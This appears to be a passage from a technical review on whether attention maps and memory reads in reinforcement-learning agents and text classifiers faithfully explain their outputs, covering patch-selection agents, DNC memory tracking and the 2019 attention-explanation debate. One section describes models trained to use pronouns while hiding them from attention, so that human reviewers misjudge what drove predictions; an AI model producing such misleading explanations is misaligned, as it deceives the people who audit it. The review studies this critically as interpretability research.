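This is possible because a fixed set of cells with a wide view can deliver different information at every step, as the contents of the cells change while the attention weights stay the same. George used a vision network with 15 convolutional layers, which gives each cell a wider view than the original design does. Another version dropped the ConvLSTM and replaced the policy LSTM with a transformer. It played all four games well, but its maps still barely responded to events in Enduro and Pacman. In Pong, one of its four heads responded to the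 ball. Since this version had no ConvLSTM to spread information across the grid, the convolutional layers alone may be enough to make a map misleading.

The Enduro agent trained for only 30 million steps, compared with 2 billion in the seven-game comparison of Mott and colleagues. More training might have produced maps that tracked the cars, so the thesis is weak evidence against the original observations. It is better evidence that an agent can play reasonably well before its maps become informative.

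### Ten patches out of 529

The attention maps would be easier to interpret if each weight applied to raw pixels and the agent received nothing from the rest of the frame. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes attention over a network's feature maps from a bottleneck that selects parts of the input before any encoding. Tang, Nguyen and Ha built an agent with this kind of bottleneck in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (2020).

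Their agent shrinks each frame to 96 by 96 pixels and cuts it into 529 overlapping patches of 7 by 7 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, a patch has 147 numbers. If $X$ is the matrix of all patches, one per row, the agent computes

$$A = \text{softmax}\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{147}}\,(XW_k)(XW_q)^\top\Big)$$

where $W_k$ and $W_q$ are trained matrices that reduce each patch to four numbers. Each row of $A$ sums to one and distributes one patch's "vote" among all 529. The sum of a column is the total vote for one patch, which serves as its importance. The agent keeps the ten most important patches and discards the others.

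The controller, an LSTM with 16 units, receives only the positions of the selected patches, as ten pairs of coordinates, and not their contents. The whole agent has 3,667 parameters, compared with 445,955 for a conventional agent that Tang and colleagues used as a baseline. Gradient descent can't train a step that keeps ten patches and drops the rest, so they used an evolution strategy, which tries many variations of the parameters and moves towards the ones that score best.

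Hard selection gives a stronger guarantee than soft attention does. If a change to the frame leaves the same ten patches in the same order, the controller's input and response stay the same. In Mott and colleagues' soft-attention agent, every weight is positive, so a change in any cell normally alters the answers at least slightly. The patches also contain no information from their surroundings or from earlier frames, and the selection step has no memory. The controller receives only the ten positions from each frame, which convey at most about 90 bits because there are about 2^90 ways to choose and order ten patches out of 529.

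The discarded patches still have some influence, because all 529 contribute to the votes. A position can also be informative because of what is missing from it. Tang and colleagues trained new agents in a driving game after replacing the grass around the road with random noise. The attention step picked only patches of noise, never the road, yet the agents learned to drive moderately well. They averaged 452 points with 5 patches, 577 with 10 and 660 with 20, where 900 counts as solving the task. The researchers call this a noise-avoiding policy. The positions of the noise presumably told the controller where the road was not. The highlighted patches show exactly what the agent selected, but someone looking at them could easily miss that it was following the road.

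### Scores with altered backgrounds

Tang and colleagues tested the agent on two tasks. In CarRacing, the agent drives a car seen from above, losing 0.1 points per step and earning an equal share of 1,000 points for each track tile it visits. In DoomTakeCover, the agent moves left and right in a 3D room to dodge monsters' fireballs and gets a point for every step it survives, up to 2,100. An average of 900 over 100 episodes counts as solving CarRacing, and 750 counts as solving DoomTakeCover. The patch agent averaged 914 (standard deviation 15) in CarRacing and 1,125 (standard deviation 589) in DoomTakeCover.

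They then changed the appearance of both tasks without retraining the agents. The table compares the patch agent with three others. The world-model agent compresses each frame into a code learned by reconstructing images. The genetic agent has the same architecture as the world-model agent, but an evolutionary method trained all its parts together for the task. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

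| Version of the task | Patch agent | World model | Genetic | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarRacing, original | 914 | 901 | 859 | 865 |
| Different road and grass colours | 866 | 655 | 442 | 505 |
| Black bars at the sides | 900 | 166 | 675 | 615 |
| Red blob beside the road | 898 | 446 | 833 | 855 |
| DoomTakeCover, original | 1,125 | 959 | – | – |
| Higher walls | 934 | 243 | – | – |
| Different floor | 1,120 | 218 | – | – |
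| Floating text | 1,035 | 240 | – | – |

The patch agent's small losses follow from its design. Black bars can affect its controller only by changing which patches the agent selects, but they can disturb every number in the world model's code. The results therefore support the claim that the agent rarely selected background.

However, the choice of changes favoured the agent. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their modifications suit attention-based methods and left the important objects alone. The agent failed under other changes. When they drew a second lane beside the road, it crossed over and drove there. When they played a video in the background, it selected patches showing a cat and neglected the road. The original agent scored −58 when noise replaced the grass.

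In such failures, the highlighted patches help diagnose the problem. The controller had learned to steer by the positions of road edges but was now receiving the positions of a cat. Successful episodes are harder to explain, because the controller may use the ten positions in any way or ignore them.

### Steering by a single region

*Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (Pinto and Tavares, 2025) later reduced the input much further by replacing the patches with proto-objects, which are connected regions of similar colour. The agent reduces the frame to at most eight colours, finds the connected regions, and describes each with 11 numbers, including its colour, size and position. Frames have about 13 regions in CarRacing and 11 in DoomTakeCover. The agent selects one region and sends the two coordinates of its centre to an LSTM with 16 units. The agent has 1,406 parameters.

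Pinto and Tavares retrained the patch agent with the same reduced training budget as the single-region agent. In CarRacing, the single-region agent averaged 910 and the patch agent 889. In DoomTakeCover, they averaged 931 and 959, which is not a significant difference. A larger version that selected ten regions reached 1,193. Pinto and Tavares tested only the original tasks, so it is unknown whether the new agent tolerates altered backgrounds as well as the patch agent does.

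In CarRacing, the agent selects the smaller area of grass, whose centre usually lies in the direction the car has to turn. The highlighted region contains no road, but the road forms part of the grass's outline, so the centre of the grass shifts when the road bends.

DoomTakeCover shows more plainly that knowing what an agent saw doesn't explain what it did. The single-region agent ignores the fireballs. It watches the rightmost monster and moves left and right in a steady rhythm, which works because the monsters aim at where the agent is when they fire. The patch agent highlights fireballs and walls but scores about the same, so Pinto and Tavares suspect that its LSTM may also rely mainly on rhythmic movement and not use the fireballs' positions. A viewer who saw only the highlighted patches would naturally conclude that the agent sees the fireballs coming and dodges them.

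Similar scores are weak evidence for this, because different strategies can be equally successful. The input is small, so a direct test is easy. An experimenter could record the patch agent's 20 coordinates, replace those that belong to fireballs with positions from another episode, and leave the LSTM's state unchanged. If the agent kept to its rhythm, the highlighted fireballs were not affecting its moves. Repeating the test on the ten-region agent would be a useful comparison, since that agent appeared to react to fireballs more.

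## Experiments on whether attention weights explain the output

Mott and colleagues tested their Atari agent by pasting a fish into the frame and by discarding small attention weights. La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi (2020) ran the most direct test on an external memory in *Explainable Inference on Sequential Data via Memory-Tracking*. They recorded which parts of the input a DNC read most while answering, then gave the network only the most-read part and checked whether its answer stayed the same. Most other experiments of this kind use text classifiers, and in 2019 they led to a dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's output at all.

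### A DNC that is easier to track

In a standard DNC, it is hard to tell which input a memory row came from. La Rosa and colleagues therefore simplified the architecture. Their write head cannot search by content, and its free gates are gone, so it writes only where the allocation weighting $a_t$ points and usage never falls:

$$w^w_t = g^w_t\,a_t, \qquad u_t = u_{t-1} + w^w_{t-1}$$

As long as one row is completely unused, the allocation formula gives that row a weight of 1 and every other row exactly 0, so each step writes only to a new row. With content-based writing, several facts about the same character in a story could end up in one row.

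In *A Discussion about Explainable Inference on Sequential Data via Memory-Tracking*, La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi (2021) removed the temporal links because the links slowed training and lowered performance, so the read heads use only content lookup. They also stopped feeding the read vectors back to the controller. Such feedback lets the network write information it has just read from other rows into a new row. Without it, a read can affect only the output of the same step, though the controller can still carry an input forward in its hidden state and write it into every later row.

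The controller still has a direct path to the output. To make the network rely less on this path, La Rosa and colleagues used bypass dropout, which randomly switches off part of the controller's output during training.

### From rows to a ranking of inputs

At each step, an explanation module finds the memory rows whose write weight is above average and links them to the current input. While the network answers, the module records the rows with the highest read weights at each step, usually the top ten. It then counts how many of these reads fall on each part of the input and ranks the parts by count.

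La Rosa (2020) gives a small example in a blog post with the same title as the paper. A story has four sentences of three, two, one and two words, and each word has its own row. If the network's reads fall on words 2, 3, 5, 1, 5 and 7, the first sentence gets three reads, the second two, the fourth one and the third none. The sentences are therefore ranked 1, 2, 4, 3.

The example also shows a bias towards long sentences. Even if the six reads had fallen on random words, the first sentence would have received the most on average, because it has three of the eight words. The count also ignores differences in weight among the top ten rows, as does the average in the block-puzzle analysis.

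La Rosa and colleagues rank whole sentences rather than treat each memory row as a record of one word, because an LSTM controller mixes its inputs. But the controller also mixes information across sentences, so a row linked to the fourth sentence may hold information from the first.

### Finding the relevant corridor cell

La Rosa and colleagues first tried the method on a modified T-maze. Each of the 25 corridor cells shows a symbol for north or south, and the agent receives a number at the start that identifies the cell with the correct symbol. The agent has to remember that symbol and ignore the other 24. Its controller is an LSTM with 128 units, and its memory has 50 rows and one read head. The average reward over ten training runs gradually approached the maximum.

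At the junction, the researchers checked whether the row from the relevant cell was among the two most-read rows. They allowed two because the agent might read the row from the first step just as often. The match rate rose with the reward during training, and they report that it stayed at 60% or higher even in the worst cases. Two rows chosen at random from the 26 or so that the agent had written would include the relevant one only about 8% of the time, so the agent clearly favoured that row when reading.

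It is less clear whether the read determined the turn, because the symbol is a single bit, which 128 LSTM units could easily carry to the junction. La Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that the network sometimes ignores the memory output and uses the LSTM's instead. The memory may still have mattered, because if the hidden state had carried the symbol forward, many later rows would probably have contained it too. There would then be no obvious reason for a search for the symbol to return the row from the relevant cell rather than a later one.

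Comparing the controller and memory terms at the T-maze junction, as suggested for the block puzzle, would show which term favoured the correct turn. La Rosa and colleagues don't report this comparison.

### Choosing the end of a story

The larger experiment used the Story Cloze Test, in which a model reads a four-sentence story and chooses between two endings. The network had 512 memory rows and four read heads, and it chose the correct ending in 72.1% of test cases. When La Rosa and colleagues set the LSTM's direct output to zero, accuracy fell only to 68.8%. The memory path was therefore enough for most of the network's accuracy, although the LSTM still produced the write vectors and read keys.

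To test the ranking, the researchers gave the network a single sentence of the story with the same two endings and checked whether it chose the same ending as before, right or wrong. They did the same with an untrained network and one trained on shuffled labels. The table gives the percentage of repeated choices.

| Network and stories | Best-ranked sentence | Random sentence | Worst-ranked sentence |
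|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, training set | 66.0 | 57.5 | 51.3 |
| Trained, development set | 73.3 | 60.0 | 53.3 |
| Trained, test set | 63.8 | 55.6 | 53.6 |
| Untrained | 56.0 | – | 55.4 |
| Trained on shuffled labels, test set | 51.8 | – | 62.8 |

The ranking contains some information, since the best-ranked sentence did better than a random one in all three sets. But with two endings, a network would repeat its choice about half the time by chance. If the best-ranked sentence is enough to fix the choice in some share of the test cases, and the network repeats its choice half the time in the rest, a result of 63.8% means that share is about 28%.

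Even that estimate is probably too high, because the endings stay in the input, and a network that prefers one ending for its wording will repeat its choice whatever the story. The untrained network repeated its choice in about 56% of cases, and using that as the chance level lowers the estimate to about 18%. A better baseline would come from giving the trained network both endings without the story.

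A random sentence is also a weak baseline. La Rosa and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a model can do well on this test with only one sentence of the story. Always choosing the last sentence, or the longest, might reproduce as many predictions as the read counts do. However, the network had never trained on one-sentence stories, so some of its changed answers may reflect the unfamiliar input rather than a bad ranking.

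La Rosa and colleagues call the best-ranked sentences "prime implicants", a term from logic for a minimal set of facts that guarantees a conclusion. The term is too strong, because these sentences fail to reproduce the prediction in more than a third of cases.

The result with shuffled labels is a more serious problem for the ranking. In that network, the least-read sentence reproduced the prediction more often than the most-read one. La Rosa and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to choose the ending least similar to what it read. If so, the reads still affected the choice, but the most-read sentence counted against the chosen ending, and a read count doesn't show whether a sentence counted for or against an ending.

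The ranking also depends on how many rows the module records per step. On the development set, the best-ranked sentence reproduced 75.6% of predictions with one row per step, 71.1% with 25, and only 40.0% when the module recorded every row above the median. (All the sufficiency scores for this set are multiples of 1/45, as if they came from 45 cases, so the difference between 75.6% and 71.1% may be only two cases.)

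One published example shows why the rankings need such tests. In a story about Earl, who gets up early to make coffee, the network chose the ending in which his roommates made coffee. About 96% of the counted reads fell on the two sentences about Earl. The sentence where the smell wakes the roommates got none, and the one where they want coffee too got 4%. Most people would point to those last two sentences to explain the ending, so the ranking is not very plausible. It could still be faithful if the network relied on the word "coffee" in the first sentence.

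### Rewriting sentences

The abstract of the 2020 paper also says that the prediction changes when the best sentences are removed, which would show that they are necessary. But the paper gives no figures for this. The 2021 discussion has one relevant example, a story about two people who meet in an online game and fall in love. The network gave the romantic ending a probability of 89%. La Rosa and colleagues then rewrote individual sentences:

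| Change to the story | Share of reads | Probability of the romantic ending |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89% |
| Fourth sentence: they never met in person | 39% | 61% |
| Third sentence: they never talked again | 36% | 78% |
| Second sentence: she played another game | 21% | 89% |
| Third and fourth sentences together | 75% | 37% |

The effects follow the ranking, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the new third and fourth sentences contradict the romance, while the new second sentence only leaves out the meeting. Rewriting a sentence changes both the memory and the controller's hidden state. The example therefore tests whether the sentence influenced the prediction, but that influence may not have gone through the rows that the network read.

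La Rosa and colleagues compared their rankings with those from LIME, a general method that perturbs the input and fits a simple model to the changes in output. LIME assigned nearly all the importance to words in the two endings and took about 15 minutes per story, while memory tracking took a few seconds. Changing an ending is an effective way to change the choice, so LIME's low weights for the story sentences are not a mistake. Memory tracking has a narrower scope because it covers only the story.

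### Different weights with the same output

The text classifiers in the 2019 dispute work much like a single memory read. An encoder turns each word into a vector, a softmax gives each vector a weight, and a final layer classifies the weighted sum. The main difference from a DNC is that the final layer receives only this sum.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain the output, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They compared the weights with gradients, which estimate how much the output would change with a small change to each word, and with the effect of deleting each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. They mainly used a bidirectional LSTM encoder, which processes the text in both directions, but also tested a feedforward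 encoder, which processes each word separately.

| Task | τ with gradients, LSTM | τ with gradients, feedforward |
|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| bAbI, one supporting fact | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| bAbI, two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| bAbI, three supporting facts | 0.30 | 0.76 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.37 means the two rankings put a random pair of words in the same order about 68% of the time, and a τ of 0.84 means they do so 92% of the time. The difference between the encoders suggests that the weights are less informative when each vector contains information from other words. Jain and Wallace point out that gradients are not a ground truth either. The LSTM also got only 48% of the bAbI questions with two supporting facts right, so its attention weights on that task come from a model that often failed.

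Jain and Wallace's second experiment changed the weights and kept the word vectors fixed. In one movie review, randomly shuffling the weights changed the predicted score by a median of 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. For many texts, they found weights close to the greatest possible distance from the originals. They argued that a heatmap of the new weights would highlight entirely different words and be an equally plausible explanation of the same prediction.

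Medical notes that indicated diabetes were an exception. A few words in these notes identify the condition, and moving attention weight away from those words changed the prediction considerably.

### Erasing weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They asked only whether the weights identify the vectors that matter to the final layer, regardless of which words those vectors represent. In models that sorted texts into five or ten classes, they set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the classification changed.

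High weights mattered more than low ones. In 8.7% of questions from Yahoo Answers, removing the most-attended sentence changed the decision but removing a random sentence didn't. The reverse happened in 1.3%. But in 84% to 90% of cases across four datasets, neither removal changed the decision. One reason is that several sentences in a question about sport, for example, may each be enough to identify the topic.

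Serrano and Smith then removed vectors in order of attention until the decision changed, and compared this with other orders. If attention identified the most important vectors, few removals would be needed. Ordering by attention usually did better than a random order, but in 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, an order based on gradients needed fewer removals in more than half of the cases.

The type of encoder made a large difference here too. With a recurrent encoder, the decision often did not change until most of the vectors had been removed. It changed much sooner with an encoder that combined only neighbouring words, and sooner still with no encoder. In models without an encoder, attention was generally at least as good a guide as gradients. Serrano and Smith infer that recurrent encoders spread the important information across many positions.

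### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. The classifier reduces a movie review, which averages 179 words in the data, to one number. They argued that this leaves so much freedom that other weights can unsurprisingly give the same result. They also argued that attention can provide *an* explanation without being the only one.

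Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the models needed attention by training versions with equal weights on every word and comparing F1 scores, a measure of accuracy. On two news datasets, the scores fell only slightly, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. On the diabetes notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They concluded that the news tasks could not show whether attention weights explain the output, because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

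Next, they trained eight models that differed only in their random starting points. On short movie reviews, the attention weights were similar across the models. On notes that didn't indicate diabetes, the weights varied widely even without an adversary, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for those notes less surprising.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole adversarial models to imitate the original's predictions with different attention weights. This is harder than changing the weights for each text separately, because one set of parameters has to work for every text. They succeeded, though the weights differed less than in Jain and Wallace's search. On the longer IMDb reviews, the adversarial model scored 0.906 and the original 0.902, and the average distance between their attention weights was 0.405 out of a maximum of about 0.69.

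Finally, they used each model's attention weights in a simpler network that processes words separately. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short reviews | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

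The original weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned itself. The adversarial weights were much worse in three of the four tasks. These results are good evidence that ordinary attention tends to pick out informative words, but they don't establish that the LSTM used those words to classify the text.

Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their adversarial models should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation. A second model with different attention shows that the predictions alone don't determine the attention weights, but the first model's weights may still accurately describe its own computation.

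### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to use certain words while giving them almost no attention. They added a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda\,\log\Big(1 - \sum_{i\in I}\alpha_i\Big)$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the attention on word $i$, $I$ is the set of words to hide, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows as more attention falls on those words.

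In one task, the model had to identify a person's gender from a biography, with labels based only on the pronouns. A bidirectional LSTM normally put 96.8% of its attention on the pronouns and got every case right. When trained with a penalty on attention to the pronouns, it put less than a millionth of one percent there and still got every case right. Without the pronouns in the text, the same kind of model reached only 63.3% accuracy, so the penalised model must have been using them.

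To find out how the models still used pronouns that received little attention, Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining attention on the pronouns to zero in the trained models. The LSTM's accuracy stayed above 99% because its recurrent connections had copied the pronoun information into the vectors of neighbouring words. The accuracy of a model without an encoder fell to about 50%. That model had learned longer pronoun vectors, which added enough to the sum even with tiny attention weights, but not once the weights were zero.

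Three graduate students read biographies with highlights showing the attention of models that predicted whether a person was a physician or a surgeon. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when the attention was ordinary and none when it was manipulated, although the manipulated model still relied on gender. They rated the manipulated highlights almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones, at 2.67 against 3.00 on a four-point scale.

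The method didn't always work. When the task was to judge the sentiment of a review followed by an unrelated sentence, hiding the review lowered the LSTM's accuracy from 76.9% to 61.0%. The accuracy of BERT, a larger model, stayed at about 90%.

### What carries over to agents with memory

The spreading of information applies directly to a DNC, because its rows also come from a recurrent network. It is more limited, however. In a bidirectional LSTM, the vector for word 3 can contain information about word 20, but a controller's row from step 3 can contain nothing from later steps unless the agent writes to it again. If a T-maze agent reads only rows from before it saw the relevant symbol, those reads can't have supplied the symbol. (MERLIN's rows are different, because half of each row summarises later events.)

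Pruthi and colleagues also trained manipulated models to copy and reverse sequences, and in some of them the attention fell one or two positions away from the correct item. A DNC could likewise retrieve the symbol from the row just after the relevant cell. La Rosa and colleagues' match would usually count this as a failure, so it may understate how often the agent retrieved the right information.

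Agents that store each observation separately should be easier to interpret. Attention was a better guide to the output in classifiers that had a simple encoder or no encoder, and the Minecraft agents of Oh and colleagues are similar in that each memory row depends on a single frame.

The problem is worse in a DNC because the controller also has a direct path to the output. In Pruthi and colleagues' LSTM, information could move to other words, but it still had to pass through the attention-weighted sum. Zeroing the read weight on a DNC's memory row, as Serrano and Smith did with attention weights on words, tests only one of the routes to the output.

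Jain and Wallace's finding about alternative weightings applies only partly to external-memory agents. At a single step, an agent chooses among a few actions, so many different reads can lead to the same choice. But in a standard DNC, each read also goes back to the controller and affects where the heads can move next. An alternative weighting that leaves the current action unchanged may still change a later one, so it is a rival explanation only if it preserves the agent's behaviour for the rest of the episode. In the simplified DNC, reads have no later effects, so an alternative weighting only has to preserve the current action.

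Pruthi and colleagues' result shows that a designer could train an agent to produce a misleading trace. It doesn't suggest that ordinary agents hide what they use, since nothing in their training rewards hiding it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's controls are the most useful contributions for agent research. Training a DNC with equal read weights would show whether the task needs selective reading. Comparing traces from several training runs would show how much of a pattern comes from the random starting point. This can't be determined from the single published traces of the DNC.

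### Changing what the memory holds

The dispute has not been settled in general. *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023) still presents it through the arguments of Jain and Wallace and of Wiegreffe and Pinter. It describes two responses: redesigning the attention mechanism, and training models so that small perturbations affect their attention less. The single-mask proposal in the 2025 paper *Pay Attention to What and Where?* is an example of the first.

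Two papers from 2026 test memory by interfering with it. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* blocks access to the whole summary, which can show whether the agent needs the summary but not whether a particular item in it produced a particular action. *Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?* uses a more specific test, swapping a single retrieval, but it studies video models.

The simplified DNC would suit such a swap on an agent because its controller never receives the read vector. In the modified T-maze, an experimenter could replace the relevant cell's row just before the junction with a row from an episode with the opposite symbol. With the hidden state and read weighting fixed, only the new content could change the turn.

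Some agents built on language models keep their memories as text, which makes an edit easier to design. If a stored note lists a meeting for Tuesday, the experimenter can change it to Thursday and see which day the agent books. But the agent may still have the original day elsewhere, just as a DNC controller may have the road sign in its hidden state. If the conversation that mentioned Tuesday is still in the model's input, the experimenter has to change or remove it too. Otherwise, an agent that books Tuesday may have read the altered note but followed the conversation.

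## Scores against plain recurrent baselines

Benchmark scores affect how far to trust a memory trace. If a plain recurrent network, which has only a hidden vector, solves a task as well as an external-memory agent does, the agent's controller could probably solve it alone, and the reads in the trace may make no difference. If plain recurrent networks fail, the agent more likely depends on its external memory. Both inferences require that the recurrent network had a fair chance to learn the task, which is unclear for several published baselines.

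### Answering questions about stories

Graves and colleagues trained a single DNC on all 20 types of bAbI question, with 10,000 examples of each. It got 3.8% of test questions wrong on average and failed two types, where failure means an error rate above 5%. The best earlier network trained on all types together had an average error of 7.5% and failed six.

That earlier network was the end-to-end memory network of 2015, which also has an external memory. The comparison is therefore between two memory designs, so it can't show that memory is better than recurrence. The DNC also had the harder input, because it received each story word by word. Earlier work used whole-sentence representations, which make the sequences much shorter.

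Graves and colleagues report that the DNC also did much better than an LSTM and a neural Turing machine. They tuned the LSTM fairly, searching a grid of training settings for all three architectures. But the 3.8% comes from the best of 20 trained networks, selected by validation error. Scoring only the best run favours architectures whose results vary. A design that reaches 4% error in one run out of 20 and 20% in the rest would beat one that reaches 10% every time. The DNC is prone to this variation, since only some of the DNCs that Franke and colleagues trained on bAbI converged.

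### Following and searching graphs

The comparison on graph traversal is much more one-sided. The networks trained on a series of lessons with increasingly large graphs and long paths, and moved to the next lesson when they got 90% of the answers completely right. Graves and colleagues searched extensively over settings, but their best LSTM was still on the first lesson after almost two million examples, with an average accuracy of 37%. The DNCs averaged 98.8% on the last lesson after about one million examples. The difference is larger than these figures suggest, because the DNCs were on the hardest lesson while the LSTM was still on the easiest.

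The task suits the DNC unusually well. Every training graph is new, so the network cannot store the connections in its weights. Edge labels repeat across the graph, so the network has to find the one triple that matches both the current node and the required edge. A DNC's content lookup does this in a single read by returning the complete row that best matches a partial key. An LSTM would have to learn an equivalent operation inside its hidden vector.

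The full Underground map also contains a lot of information. It has 84 links, each with three labels between 0 and 999, which would come to about 2,500 bits if every label were independent. The true figure is lower because station names repeat, but it is still far more than the single bit in a T-maze.

The DNCs' scores on the two harder graph tasks have no recurrent baseline because the LSTM had already failed on the easiest one, so the scores can only be compared with guessing. If each station had three outgoing links and only one shortest path existed, choosing links at random would find a four-step path about once in 81 attempts. The DNCs found 55.3% of these paths, far more than guessing would, but an ordinary search algorithm would find them all.

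On the family tree, the DNCs correctly answered 81.8% of questions about four-step relations, such as maternal great-uncle. The tree has 21 people, so a random guess would be right about 5% of the time. This score doesn't measure external memory alone. The network had to learn 400 relation labels, each standing for a chain of two to five links. Because the labels kept the same meaning in every training graph, the network could store the meanings in its parameters and use the memory only for the people.

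Part of the weakness on shortest paths may come from giving the 2016 networks ten planning steps regardless of the graph's size. Shamshoum and colleagues argue that no fixed number can be enough. A DNC can save steps by packing several facts into one row, but a row holds a limited amount, so it can cut the number of steps by at most some factor $k$. If a conventional algorithm needs $T(n)$ steps for an input of size $n$, the DNC needs at least $T(n)/k$. With $T(n) = n$ and $k = 5$, ten steps can be enough only up to $n = 50$.

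Experiments by Shamshoum and colleagues support this argument. They trained DNCs on graphs with at most 75 edges, and those with one planning step per edge handled larger graphs better than those with ten steps. The 55.3% therefore probably underestimates what a DNC can do. But the experiments compare DNCs with one another, so they don't show how much an LSTM would gain from extra time. Extra planning time also can't explain the LSTM's failure on traversal, which the DNC solved without a planning phase.

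### Learning the block puzzle

Mini-SHRDLU is the most relevant DNC comparison for agents because the networks learned the task by reinforcement learning. Graves and colleagues trained 20 DNC agents and 20 LSTM agents, with different random starting points, on a curriculum of 25 lessons. Only the DNC completed the curriculum. An agent finished a lesson when it satisfied an average of 85% of the relevant constraints.

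The puzzle requires an agent to store several goals without knowing which one it will need. Ten goals of six constraints each take at most about 460 bits, including their identifying letters. An LSTM with a few hundred units could in principle hold that. The DNC's likely advantage is that it can write each goal to separate rows and later use the goal's letter to find them. Storing one goal then doesn't disturb the others.

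This baseline is fairly strong for the field, with many training runs and settings chosen by large grid searches. It is also narrow, because Graves and colleagues designed both the architecture and the tasks, and they compared the DNC agent with only one kind of recurrent network. The results support the claim that the DNC learns to store and retrieve many arbitrary items more easily than an LSTM does, but not the broader claim that it learns memory tasks in general more easily.

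### MERLIN's advantage and where it comes from

Wayne and colleagues compared MERLIN mainly with two agents that learn entirely from reward. RL-LSTM passes its encoded observations to an LSTM. RL-MEM adds an external memory with three read heads and writes one new row per step, as MERLIN does, but its reward-trained LSTM produces the row's contents. The table shows how often each agent reached the goal in 90 seconds on four navigation tasks.

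| Agent | Standard maze | No skyline | Large maze | Changing doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERLIN | 40 | 29 | 24 | 32 |
| RL-LSTM | 24 | 24 | 11 | 19 |
| RL-MEM | 24 | 24 | 11 | 19 |
| Human testers | 31 | 29 | 19 | 24 |

The two baselines have the same scores on all four tasks, so adding an external memory to a reward-trained agent made no measurable difference. MERLIN did better in every maze, by a factor of more than two in the large one and by only about a fifth when the skyline was missing. (The human scores are a loose reference point, since they come from two professional game testers who had 15 minutes of practice on each task.)

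An agent can score well by exploring quickly, so goal counts alone wouldn't prove that MERLIN remembers the goal. RL-LSTM, for example, reached the goal about once every four seconds in the standard maze. The large maze gives more direct evidence, because only MERLIN got faster at finding the goal again on successive visits. The baselines evidently explored each time as if the goal were new, although RL-MEM had 1,350 memory rows.

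MERLIN's gain therefore depends on the prediction losses as well as the memory matrix. The prediction losses aren't enough on their own either, because learning suffered badly when Wayne and colleagues removed the memory and kept the predictor. The losses train the agent to store a useful description of what it sees, and the memory keeps that description until the agent needs it. Neither produces much of the gain without the other, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage comes from each.

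The researchers also trained UNREAL, an existing agent that learns extra prediction tasks alongside reward. It did worse than MERLIN and both baselines, which supports this account. Prediction alone is therefore not enough, though UNREAL differs from MERLIN in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the cause.

Some of the gap might still come from how the researchers trained the baselines. They trained MERLIN's policy at four times the baselines' learning rate in the 3D tasks and ten times their rate in the card game. For all the parameters of RL-LSTM and RL-MEM, they used the same lower rate as for MERLIN's predictor. This doesn't prove that the baselines were badly tuned, since a higher rate might have destabilised them. Wayne and colleagues describe RL-LSTM as well tuned, but they publish only the final settings, so the claim is hard to check.

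### A longer training window

Another possible explanation is the short training window. Agents in the 3D tasks calculated gradients over 20 steps, which handicaps MERLIN less than the baselines because MERLIN can learn what to store from immediate predictions.

Wayne and colleagues tested this by making the window ten times longer for the baselines. This improved their scores on several tasks, so part of the original gap came from the window rather than the architecture. The baselines still scored below MERLIN and needed much more training. In the water-maze task, where an agent may not return to a given maze for a long time, the longer window had no effect.

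The card-matching game is the stronger test because its window covered the whole 24-move episode. RL-LSTM and RL-MEM still couldn't solve it, while MERLIN found an optimal strategy, so the delay between seeing a card and using it was not the obstacle. The baselines had to learn three skills from occasional points: recognising pictures, associating them with positions and retrieving them later. The game made recognition harder by slightly rotating, shifting and enlarging each picture at every viewing. MERLIN's reconstruction loss trained the first two skills at every step, whether or not the agent scored.

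This game is also the only task on which Wayne and colleagues tried a DNC agent, because the computation a full DNC needs grows with the square of the number of time steps. They report the DNC's result as a learning curve and state that MERLIN did qualitatively better than the comparison models on every task. The DNC's success in the block puzzle therefore doesn't necessarily extend to tasks with images, even when there are few items to remember.

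To choose the right door in the latent-learning task, an agent needs to remember only which of two objects was in which arm, yet both reward-trained baselines chose at random. In 2001, Bakker's LSTM had solved T-mazes that required similarly little memory. But Bakker's agent saw a simple code at the start, whereas the agents here saw objects in a 3D scene and had to remember them for longer than the training window.

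### A weak LSTM on Atari

Mott and colleagues compared their attention agent with two agents that had no attention bottleneck. One was a feedforward network and the other added an LSTM with 256 units. The scores below cover 57 Atari games and use the same scale as the comparison of query types.

| Agent | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 407.1% | 1,649.0% |
| Feedforward | 284.5% | 1,479.5% |
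| LSTM | 45.0% | 1,222.0% |

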